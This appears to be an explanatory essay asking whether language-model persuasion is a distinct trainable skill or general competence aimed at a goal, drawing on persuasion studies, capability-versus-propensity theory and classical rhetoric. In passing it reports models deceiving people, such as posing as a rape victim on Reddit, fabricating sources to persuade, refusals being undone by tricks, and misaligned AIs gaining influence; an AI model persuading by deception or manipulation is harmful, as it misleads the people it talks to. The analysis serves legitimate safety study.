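# Is persuasion a separate capability of language models, or general competence put to a purpose?

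## The claim and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. After further training they answer questions, hold conversations and write to order, and some of what they write changes people's minds. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) cites several experiments with human participants in which models matched or beat human persuaders. Because this ability can help a fraudster as well as a vaccination campaign, governments and AI companies have begun to treat it as a hazard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models agree to assess, and some developers test for it before releasing a model, as they do for hacking skill.

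Testing for persuasion in this way suggests that it is a separate capability, one that can vary independently of a model's other abilities. A rival view holds that it is general competence put to a purpose. On this view, a model persuades well because it argues well, writes clearly, knows the subject and reads the other person accurately, and the same abilities make it useful for everything else. If so, a safe model differs from an unsafe one in when and by what means it persuades, but hardly at all in how well it can. No single author has set out the whole view, and its parts come from people who were arguing about other things.

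The answer matters because developers could delay a separate skill, or leave it out of training, and keep the rest of the model. If persuasion is a use of general competence, they could make the model less persuasive only by making it worse at argument, writing or understanding people. An intermediate position is that persuasion rests mostly on general competence but has a further part that special practice improves. The dispute is therefore partly about how large that part is, and evidence can narrow it without settling it.

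### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is an intentional effort to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. A weather forecast that leads a family to cancel a picnic is not persuasion, because nobody was trying to stop the picnic. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence that the other person can check. Manipulation bypasses or undermines the other person's reasoning, for example by deception or false urgency. Dementaviciute and colleagues distinguish the two in nearly the same way, following a review of the field by Jones and Bergen.

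Whether persuasion is manipulative does not depend on its goal. One chatbot might show a smoker the figures on lung cancer, and another might invent a closing deadline for a free clinic. Both may have the goal of getting the smoker to quit, but only the second manipulates.

### What a model can do

The dispute depends on what "capability" means. Roughly, it means how well a model does something when it tries. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin make this precise by borrowing an old idea about human ability, that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed were it to try.

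The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. Given enough runs, it would produce any text, including a superb speech, but nobody would say it can write speeches.

"Tried" is the harder word to define. Harding and Sharadin count a language model as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output aims at X. They do not assume that the model has a will. One way to check is to see whether the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when the changes do not matter. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and gets 57. If the request becomes 24 + 34, a model that is adding will give 58. A model that had been told to output 57 whatever the question would still give 57, so its right answer to the first sum was not evidence that it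 could add.

Persuasion fits this test less neatly than arithmetic does. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some abilities nearly every change to the input matters, and writing a persuasive letter is surely one of them. But the idea still applies. A model asked to persuade a shopkeeper to support a sugar tax has not tried if it writes a neutral summary of the research. If it writes a one-sided letter that doesn't persuade the shopkeeper, it has tried and failed, and only that failure counts against its ability. The word "intentional" in the definition of persuasion can be read in the same thin sense.

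One further clause does a lot of work. The analysis requires only that there be *some* set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. The conditions include the wording of the request and the settings that control how the program picks its words. A connoisseur who misjudges a vase in a dim room has not lost the ability to spot forgeries, and a model that fails under one prompt may do well under another. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do therefore has to look for the conditions that suit it. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a procedure:

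1. Decide what counts as success, and prepare many requests.
2. Run them under several sets of conditions.
3. Throw away every output in which the model did not try.
4. See whether, under any of those conditions, the model reliably succeeds in what remains.

They warn that if the third step discards nearly everything, the few remaining attempts are weak evidence about what the model can do.

Persuasive efficacy is how much the people who talk to a model change their beliefs or behaviour. It depends on those people and on the topic as well as on the model. Evaluators observe efficacy, or some stand-in for it, and infer capability from it. They also need a measure of general capability, a model's overall competence as estimated from broad tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Dementaviciute and colleagues, for instance, average each model's results on a set of hard knowledge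 and reasoning questions with its results on a test of following instructions exactly.

### What a model tends to do

Propensity, also called disposition, is how often, and in which circumstances, a model does something. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe propensities as systematic tendencies. They point out that more capability helps, or at least does no harm, whereas a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overly cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, so both earn less on average than they could, even if they can do the arithmetic.

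They also give an example close to the present question, a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate. Such a system is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, but not because it lacks skill. They complain that many current tests of propensity fail to separate it from capability or from the model's refusals.

The propensity to persuade has two parts. Willingness is whether the model tries to persuade when asked, for example when a student wants the strongest case for abolishing homework. Unprompted persuasion is persuading when nobody asked, as when a user wants a comparison of two pension plans and the model presses one of them. The two can occur separately, since a model could refuse every request for propaganda and still slant its answers to neutral questions. An evaluation that begins by instructing the model to persuade can detect willingness but not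 unprompted persuasion, and all nine methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared begin this way.

### Two invented models

An example with made-up numbers shows how willingness can hide capability. Evaluators send the same 1,000 persuasion requests to two models. Model A attempts 5% of them and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. Model B attempts 90% and succeeds in 20% of its attempts.

| | Model A | Model B |
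|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts | 50 | 900 |
| Successes | 30 | 180 |
| Score if a refusal counts as zero | 3% | 18% |
| Score if refusals are left out | 60% | 20% |

If a refusal counts as zero, the score is the share of requests attempted multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed, which gives 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 for A and 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for B. B then looks six times as persuasive as A, but if we exclude refusals, A looks three times as persuasive as B.

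Both rules are valid. Dementaviciute and colleagues, who found real scores that mix ability and willingness in this way, note that counting refusals as zero describes a model as deployed, while leaving them out describes it when it is willing. The 3% and 18% figures are therefore the ones to use for predicting how much persuasion each model will produce next month. The 60% figure is more useful for judging what A could do if a user got around its refusals. If a trick raised A's willingness to 90% and its success rate held at 60%, its successes would go from 30 to 540.

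Leaving out refusals does not make the comparison fair. A's 60% comes from only 50 attempts, so the ordinary margin of error runs from about 46% to 74%, compared with 17% to 23% for B. The 50 requests that A accepted may also have been the easy ones. If B succeeded on 30 of those 50 and on 150 of its other 850 attempts, its overall rate would still be 20%, even though the two models did equally well on the requests both attempted. Scoring both models on only the shared requests removes any difference in difficulty, but it leaves out B's other 850 attempts.

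Comparing several tests brings another problem, since one may count dollars handed over and another changed opinions. Researchers get round it by comparing the order in which each test places the models. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two orders agree: 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse, and about 0 for no relation. The usual version is Spearman's rho. When there are no ties,

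ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two lists. If one test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, every d is 1 or −1, the squares add up to 4, and rho is 0.6. For models A and B, the order with refusals counted and the order without them give a rho of −1.

### How post-training bears on this

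After a language model has learned to predict text, and before its release, the developer shapes how it behaves through post-training. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model (Harding and Sharadin call it a preference model), which scores new replies, and then trains the language model to produce replies that score well.

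Harding and Sharadin argue that post-training changes how often a model tries and, for most capabilities, not whether it succeeds when it tries. Their reasons are that post-training changes the model little compared with the training before it, that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour, and that a modest amount of further training or cleverly worded prompts undo the effect. On their account, a model taught to refuse requests for hate speech can still write it. They recommend measuring and reporting the propensity to try alongside the ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues add that developers can measure ability on its own by testing a model before its final safety training.

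These are good general reasons to expect that a model that refuses to use a skill still has it, but Harding and Sharadin tested none of them on persuasion. The reasons also don't cover every kind of post-training. A reward model can score replies on how much they persuade a listener, and training on that score targets the skill itself. It may then be hard to tell whether the training taught the model something new or drew out an ability it already had. As a rough guide, Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a model needs very little further training to succeed, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability.

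Harding and Sharadin acknowledge an awkward case for their analysis. Suppose post-training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training had removed the ability. Philosophers address this by also requiring that the model have some available action that would lead to success. For a text model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. If a perfect filter blocks the outputs instead, the model keeps the ability, but the whole system of model and filter lacks it.

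### Differential technological development

The hope of delaying some AI abilities while others go ahead draws on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of others, and called this policy differential technological development. He wanted vaccines and sensors to come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines to come before the machines. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, restates the principle in terms of relative timing and favours hurrying technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it. The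 principle applies to persuasion only if persuasion is a separate capability, because nobody can change the order of two things that arrive together. Bostrom regarded developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, except those made by countries one trusts. If persuasion is general competence put to a purpose, it is probably neutral in this sense, and developers would have little to gain from trying to hold back persuasion alone.

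## The case that persuasion is general competence aimed at a goal

The case that persuasion is general competence rests on an overlap: a good persuader and a good teacher draw on the same abilities. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Persuading someone takes four abilities: knowledge of the subject, clear writing, a working picture of the listener, and skill at answering objections. Beyond these it takes very little.
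2. Teaching, advising and explaining take the same four abilities.
3. So a model that teaches, advises and explains well already has nearly everything it needs to persuade.
4. A language model can turn its abilities to whatever goal its instructions or its training give it.
5. So a model that teaches, advises and explains well can persuade well once it has the goal of persuading.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that persuasion takes very little beyond the four abilities. Without that claim, it would show only that a bad explainer makes a bad persuader, which hardly anyone disputes. In that case, a good explainer could still lack something else that persuasion requires.

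### A doctor and an advocate

Suppose a parent asks whether a nine-year-old should have the flu injection. The parent has heard that a neighbour's child caught flu from it, and mentions that the girl's grandfather lives with them. (The figures that follow are invented.)

A doctor who wants to explain the vaccine might reply, "Out of 100 children her age, about 10 catch flu in a normal winter. With the injection, about 5 do. Around 25 in 100 get a sore arm or a mild fever. It can't give her flu, because the virus in it is dead. Your neighbour's child had probably caught flu already."

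An advocate who wants the girl vaccinated might reply: "Get her the injection this week. It halves her chance of flu, and the worst she's likely to have is a sore arm or a mild fever. It can't give her flu, because the virus in it is dead. And think of her grandfather, since flu is far more dangerous at his age."

The two replies share:

- the same knowledge of the vaccine's benefits and side effects;
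- the same ability to put that knowledge in plain words;
- the same picture of the parent, who has no medical training and is worried by the neighbour's story;
- the same answer to that worry.

The doctor wants the parent to understand the choice, and the advocate wants the parent to choose the injection. The other differences follow from their different goals. The advocate brings in the grandfather, tells the parent what to do, and says "halves" where the doctor gives both numbers.

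A careful doctor avoids the word "halves" because it makes the benefit sound larger than it is. The doctor knows the same thing about wording as the advocate who uses it, so this knowledge isn't special to persuaders. Manipulation wouldn't take much more ability either. If the advocate falsely added that the clinic will run out on Friday, the lie would take less knowledge than the true parts of the reply.

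Language models already use an advocate's techniques in their ordinary answers. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit about mental health, marketing, politics and things they wanted explained simply. They then had a model label each reply with any of 40 persuasive techniques. When nobody had asked for persuasion, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, most often an appeal to logic (68.9% of replies).

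When told to be as persuasive as possible, the models mostly changed how often they used each technique. Appeals to logic rose by 8.4 percentage points, and framing, which stresses one side of a matter, rose by 18.4. Replies encouraging users to think through their own reasons fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. This is roughly what we should expect if the models were applying existing abilities to a new goal. But the label "logical appeal" fits almost any reasoned explanation, so the near-universal use of logical appeals is weak evidence of how many people the replies would persuade. Poungpeth and colleagues give the same caution. They also think that text written to persuade bears little resemblance to what models say in everyday conversation, which is a less favorable interpretation of the same numbers for the general-competence view.

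### Whether a persuader needs to read the listener

Of the four abilities, the picture of the listener is the hardest to justify including. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, had people and OpenAI's model o3 play a game in which the persuader had to talk a target into choosing one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. Which facts worked depended on what the target knew and valued. In some games the persuader could see this information, and in others had to ask for it.

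The first target was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts. When o3 could see what the program knew and valued, it won 65% of its games, against 22% for human persuaders. When it had to find this out for itself, it won 6%, no better than revealing facts at random, while humans won 29%. The researchers then replaced the program with people choosing by their own values. In the games where persuaders had to find out what these people knew and valued, o3 won 43% and humans won 37%, but o3 played only 23 such games, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On average, o3 asked 0.6 questions per game and revealed about five facts.

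So o3 could use a picture of the listener when it had one, was poor at building one, and persuaded people anyway. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a similar pattern in a British experiment with more than 42,000 participants, where models that included more facts persuaded better and tailoring messages to the person did little. If persuasion doesn't require close attention to the listener, the abilities it still needs (knowledge, clear writing and ready answers) are even more general. But a good tutor finds out what a pupil has misunderstood, so the same results suggest that teaching and persuading take somewhat different abilities, which weakens the second step of the argument.

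### Plato and Aristotle

Greek philosophers argued over much the same question in the fourth century BC. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, or public speaking, what his craft is about, as weaving is about making clothes. Gorgias says it is about speech. Socrates points out that doctors also use speech, to talk about illness. Gorgias then says that his craft produces persuasion. Socrates gets him to agree that anyone who teaches also persuades. A teacher of arithmetic, for example, persuades pupils of truths about odd and even numbers. Rhetoric is therefore not the only source of persuasion.

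Gorgias gives a good example in reply. He used to go with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery, and when the doctor failed to persuade them, he succeeded with rhetoric alone. Socrates answers that Gorgias can out-persuade the doctor only among people who know no medicine, by using some device to seem knowledgeable. On this view, rhetoric is a "habitude or knack" of pleasing people, and Socrates denies that it is an art because its practitioners cannot explain why their methods work.

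This supports only half of the modern view. Socrates denies that rhetoric has a subject of its own, but he still describes a knack that works without knowledge and that the doctor lacks. A model with that knack would persuade better than we would expect from its general competence. Socrates also doesn't keep to this position throughout the dialogue. Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, notes that he later speaks of a true rhetoric, which improves citizens and looks much like his own method of questioning.

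Aristotle's *Rhetoric* comes closer. In the first chapter, he pairs rhetoric with dialectic, the practice of reasoned debate, and observes that everyone does some of both and that neither belongs to a particular science. He thinks the most effective means of persuasion is a kind of informal deduction, so whoever reasons best and knows the subject will persuade best.

Aristotle then separates the ability from its use: "What makes a man a 'sophist' is not his faculty, but his moral purpose." A sophist here has the same skill as a dialectician but argues dishonestly. Aristotle remarks that Greek has no separate words for honest and dishonest public speakers, so "rhetorician" covers both. He answers the complaint that a clever speaker can do great harm by saying that the same is true of strength, health, wealth and generalship. Gorgias had similarly argued that if a trained boxer hits his father,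 people should blame the boxer, not the trainer.

Aristotle only partly supports this view, though. He believed that people could study persuasion systematically and get better at it, and he noticed that even exact knowledge will not convince some audiences, because they cannot be taught. A good explainer might therefore still lack something that persuasion requires. His argument also fits rational persuasion much better than manipulation. He thought that stirring up a judge's anger or pity was beside the point, and Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, interprets rhetoric in Aristotle's sense as a skill in offering proper grounds for conviction.

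### Anthropic's 2024 study

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early test of whether persuasiveness grows with general ability. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims on each, 56 in all. Human writers and five of Anthropic's Claude models each produced arguments of about 250 words for every claim. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their agreement again. The change between the two ratings was the persuasiveness score. The study had 3,832 participants.

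Among both the small models and the large ones, each new generation scored higher than the one before. Claude 3 Opus, the largest and newest, scored so close to the human writers that the difference could have been chance. As a control, the researchers had a model argue against plain facts such as the freezing point of water, and readers barely changed their views.

Rising scores are expected if persuasion is general competence, but they are weak evidence for that view because there were only five models, and successive generations differed in many ways at once. A separate persuasive skill that improved from year to year would have produced the same pattern. Anthropic did call persuasion "a general skill", but in context this means that people throughout society use it, including companies, healthcare providers and politicians, not that persuasion is general competence.

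The researchers gave each model four different instructions, and the one that allowed it to make up facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Each model had the same abilities under all four instructions, but the methods it could use changed.

The study had clear limits, many of them listed in the paper. It tested single written arguments in English, recorded people's stated beliefs straight after they read them, and used human writers who were not experts. One co-author, Clark (2025), later raised a broader doubt in *Import AI 414*, writing that many persuasion studies measure writing skill more than actual persuasion. This will trouble Clark more than it troubles someone who thinks persuasion is mostly good writing, knowledge and argument, but the remark assumes a difference between writing skill and persuasion that these studies could not detect.

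Models have since moved well ahead of human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The models were more persuasive in every comparison, and they moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale.

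The likely reason is that the models supply more information, faster. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them. Quick recall of relevant facts is one of the most general abilities a language model has, so this result fits well with the view that persuasion is general competence aimed at a goal. But supplying more information faster doesn't explain why a model writing 51 words at a time still matched coached champions.

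### Shared ingredients and shared skills

The argument so far doesn't show that persuasion and explanation are one skill, because different skills can share an ingredient. Chess and mathematical proof both use careful reasoning, yet a fine mathematician can be a poor chess player. Perhaps persuasion, unlike explanation, requires a sense of which of ten good points will move a particular person, and when to stop talking. In Plato's dialogue, Gorgias says he persuaded patients whom his brother, a doctor, could not, though his brother presumably knew his medicine and could explain it.

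A defender can answer that persuasion seems to require less specialized skill beyond general competence than chess does. Chess players draw on openings, endgames and thousands of remembered positions that are useless for proving theorems. Persuasion involves skills such as choosing which point to lead with and noticing that someone has stopped listening, which a teacher with a bored class also needs.

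The comparison with chess and mathematics also fits language models poorly. A person can study mathematics without ever playing chess, but a model trained on a huge amount of human writing learns from sermons, advertisements, court speeches and newspaper columns as well as textbooks. If persuasion requires a distinct skill, the model gets a good deal of practice at it while learning everything else. This is an inference about training, and it concedes the intermediate position, that persuasion includes a skill of its own. On this view, models in practice acquire that skill along with general competence, though extra practice might still add a lot.

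### Four predictions

How large the special part is can't be worked out from the armchair, but the view does have consequences that experiments could contradict.

1. **Persuasion scores should track general capability.** Among models that actually try, the more capable should persuade better. Dementaviciute and colleagues found this for most tests of rational persuasion, though not for most tests of manipulation. Large and repeatable gaps between models of equal general capability would count against the view.
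2. **Training for persuasion should mostly redirect ability that is already there.** If so, a little training should go a long way, a well-worded prompt should achieve much of the same gain, and further practice should soon stop helping. Steady gains that no prompt can match would point to a new skill. Simon reports that training for persuasion mattered more than model size in the British experiment, which already puts this prediction under some strain.
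3. **Willingness should vary independently of ability.** Post-training should change how often a model attempts persuasion and not how well it does when it tries, as Harding and Sharadin expect for most capabilities. In a test that asked models to argue for false claims, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models. It may have accepted the easier claims, however. This prediction also does little to separate the two views, because a model could just as well decline to use a distinct skill.
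4. **Nobody should be able to remove the skill without harming explanation.** To test this, researchers would train a model until it persuaded badly even when it tried, then check whether it could still teach, summarise and answer objections. They would also need to check, for instance with a little retraining, that the model had not merely learned to hold back. If explanation survived intact, the view would be wrong. The length and speed limits that Hackenburg and colleagues imposed did cut persuasion, by 4.2 points, but a model that may write only 51 words at a time will presumably explain less well too.

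## The case that persuasion is a distinct skill that can be trained

Some people know a subject thoroughly, write well, and can answer every objection, yet rarely change anyone's mind. Those who see persuasion as a distinct skill think these people lack something learned mostly by trying things on others and noticing what works. They argue that language models have had little of that practice, and that a developer who supplied it could make a model far more persuasive without making it better at much else. They can agree that knowledge and clear writing help, but they think these are far from enough. The arguments come from several people, not all of whom would accept the whole case.

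### Practice on real people

A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, argued that current models get "basically no practice directly interacting with humans". They learn from what people have written and, in post-training, from reward models that stand in for people's choices. The contributor thought this could teach a model to predict what people will do or believe, but not how to change it.

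Suppose a charity sends a warm personal letter to 100 people, of whom 30 give money, and a standard letter to 900 people, of whom 45 give. A model trained on the charity's files would predict a gift from 30% of people who get the warm letter and 5% of people who get the standard one. Those predictions will be right if the charity carries on as before. But if it sent the warm letters only to people who had given the previous year, a warm letter to anyone else might still bring in a gift only 5% of the time. To find out, somebody has to send warm letters to people who hadn't given and count the gifts.

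The contributor thought developers could give a model this kind of practice either by finding a cheap substitute for people, such as other AIs, or by hiring a great many people to talk to it. The first probably wouldn't work well and the second would cost a lot, so the contributor expected even very advanced systems to have "pretty poor social skills". In the same post, the contributor wrote that this could be wrong if general intelligence brings social skill without much practice, or if a model can persuade extremely well without social skill, for example by knowing far more than its listener.

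One reply pointed out that models had already beaten expert human persuaders, and attributed this partly to speed and partly to general intelligence and post-training. Another suggested that AI companies already have useful data in their chats, where some users write that the model has changed their minds. A company could compare models by how many messages this takes, though the reply warned that a model could learn to game such a measure. A comment on *my brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that a super-persuader requires a reward the model can't game and a way to train at large scale. It suggests training on a large population of real users, for instance to earn commission on sales, which are harder to fake than a polite "you've convinced me".

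The general-competence view can reasonably answer part of this. Human writing records many interventions along with their circumstances: letters with their replies, negotiations, sales manuals, and trials that randomly assigned messages to people. Another LessWrong contributor argued that anyone who can simulate a person accurately can turn prediction into persuasion by trying many arguments on the simulation and keeping whichever works best. However, a simulation built on the charity's files would repeat the charity's mistake unless it had also learned who received which letter.

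The results of the contest with human experts fit the idea that a model can persuade without social skill better than the idea that intelligence gives it that skill. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the models' advantage to how much information they supplied and how fast. The practice argument may therefore be right about social skill but wrong about how much persuasion depends on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that prompting increases a model's persuasiveness more than greater size does, largely by changing how much information the model gives and how it structures its arguments. Prompting gives a model no practice, so any gain from it must come from ability the model already had.

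### Altman's forecast

If persuasion depends on its own kind of training, it could improve faster than a model's other abilities. In a post in late October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and warned that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). He gave no reasons in the post.

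Three years later, the forecast looks partly right. Models now out-persuade expert humans in text conversations, but few people would say they do so in every setting. Models have also become superhuman at parts of mathematics and programming, so persuasion has not clearly pulled ahead. One LessWrong contributor had guessed the opposite, that superhuman mathematics would arrive long before superhuman persuasion. They reasoned that humans are harder to beat at persuasion because evolution shaped the human mind for it far more than for mathematics.

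In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best human persuaders in the near future. Linch wrote most of the article before METR, an independent evaluator, published its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In a note added afterwards, Linch considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research.

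The order in which abilities become superhuman is weak evidence of whether they are separate, though. If persuasion rose exactly in step with general capability, a model might beat the best human persuaders once its general capability reached 60 out of 100, but need to reach 90 to beat the best humans at everything. Persuasion would then become superhuman well before general intelligence did, as Altman forecast, even though the two always improved together. Someone who holds the general-competence view can therefore accept the forecast in full.

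### Persuasion beyond argument

So far, persuasion has mostly meant one party giving another reasons to believe something. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes persuasion instead as "a loose family of abilities" for getting people to do what the persuader wants. Besides argument, the family includes:

- building relationships;
- persuading large populations;
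- capturing attention and shaping what people want;
- founding new ideologies or religions;
- deceiving people;
- changing what people think others believe or will do.

Linch leaves out crude force, such as a robot pointing a gun, and unskilled bribery.

Changing what people think others believe works quite differently from argument. Linch's example is a persuader who convinces each general that all the others support a coup. Suppose there are five generals, and each will join only if at least three others do. While each expects to be alone, none of them joins. If the persuader convinces each one separately that the rest have agreed, all five join and the false claim comes true, though none of them has changed their opinion of the government. The persuader had to win their trust and keep them from checking with each other, and knowing a lot about the government would hardly have helped.

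*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, also divides influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking means encouraging users to treat the model as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. A model could be good at this without being good at arguing about tax.

Linch rates the persuasiveness of models on four rough levels: the median human, the median professional (such as a salesperson making sales), the best humans (such as Bill Clinton in a political conversation) and superhuman. Linch estimates that mid-2026 models fall between the median professional and the best humans in laboratory settings, and between the median human and the median professional in the real world. The laboratory estimate mostly reflects changes of attitude within a single text conversation, while the real-world estimate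 also covers long relationships, movement-building and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

The lower estimate is based on how little practical effect the laboratory results seem to have had. People in jobs that involve a lot of persuasion use language models about as much as other office workers do, and much less than software engineers do. Linch expects most researchers who run persuasion experiments to rate the models higher. Both estimates are one person's judgement, and workers may be slow to adopt a useful tool for many reasons.

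Some evidence suggests that laboratory tests understate what models can do. Linch compares two studies of GPT-4o, both based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. In OpenAI's study, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of the human arguments. Researchers in Zurich then secretly let the model post on the forum, where it reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap is about 1.3 standard deviations. But the studies measured different things, since contractors judged the quality of arguments and forum users reported whether they had changed their minds. The model also lied on the forum, posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The deception may have helped it persuade, but inventing a life story takes little skill beyond good writing.

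Proponents of the general-competence view can also reply that this definition is too broad to describe a separate skill. Linch's examples range from writing books to diplomacy, and the abilities these share are very general. If each instead needs its own practice, then "persuasion" is several skills, and a developer could not withhold it as a single capability.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) gives a stronger reply by showing how much influence a persuader can gain without trickery. Binder thinks most persuasion works by truthfully showing people that something is in their interests. Lyndon Johnson did this on a large scale as Democratic leader in the US Senate. The Senate handed out its 203 committee seats largely by seniority, so many senators held seats that didn't suit them. To take an invented example, if one senator held Agriculture and wanted Finance, and another wanted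 the reverse, Johnson could arrange a swap that pleased both. He traded votes, campaign money and local projects in the same way, and gained great influence over senators, many of whom disliked and distrusted him.

An AI that knew what many people wanted could search for such deals far faster than Johnson did. Binder concludes that honest persuasion alone would probably make a sufficiently intelligent model superhuman. This fits the general-competence view well, because finding good deals takes knowledge and reasoning. But a persuader must first learn what people want, which OpenAI's o3 did poorly in Moore and colleagues' policy game. Johnson was also extraordinarily persistent, and his post put him at the centre of the Senate.

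A powerful position can also make up for a lack of skill. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could target a person's close allies, constituents and social media as well as the person. Anyone who controlled nearly everything a person read would have a lot of influence over them, even with mediocre persuasive skill. This influence is a serious danger, but it comes more from access than from any skill, whether general or specific to persuasion.

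### Where the influence is missing

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why models that win debates in studies have so little visible effect elsewhere. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A few campaigns had chatbots text voters. In one, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

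Covert foreign propaganda has done no better. OpenAI's first report on such propaganda described five operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli calls the studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the model by default. Outside a study, a persuader has to earn attention and trust first, which suggests that models lack some persuasive skill other than arguing well.

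The chatbot figures are the most informative part of this evidence. Election results are a crude measure, since the advertisements could have won Republicans half a point while other events lost them much more. Advertisements also differ from conversations, so their failure is weak evidence about the ability the studies measured. OpenAI's report covers only the operations the company caught, and a more convincing one might have gone undetected.

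Safeguards could explain some of the gap, since even a capable model has little influence if it refuses to write propaganda. But GPT-4o's lies on Reddit show that safeguards don't always hold, and the campaign chatbots did send their messages, though most voters didn't answer.

Low uptake is a better explanation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, split persuasion into two steps: a voter must receive a message and then accept it. The number of minds changed is therefore

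voters contacted × share who engage × share of those who change their minds.

Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 voters and an invented 5% of those who engage change their minds. If everyone engages, as in a study, 5,000 people change their minds, but at a reply rate of 1.7%, only 85 do. The model is equally persuasive in both cases once people are talking to it. Low engagement also raises the cost of each changed mind. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform politics. Simon also thinks changing someone's existing view is even harder than getting their attention.

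*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI rather than a person. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their original position. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI had no real opinion to change, or had a fixed one, and Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with it. So people don't seem to resist a chatbot much once they are talking to it, at least on minor questions. Tomaino's participants had no reason to ignore its first message, since they had joined a study, but other people still can.

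Getting a reply is surely part of persuasion, because a message that gets a stranger to answer has changed the stranger's behaviour. The 1.7% reply rate could therefore count against the general-competence view, but it points to a missing skill only if good human canvassers, texting the same voters, would get many more replies. If they wouldn't, the obstacle is that people dislike unexpected messages.

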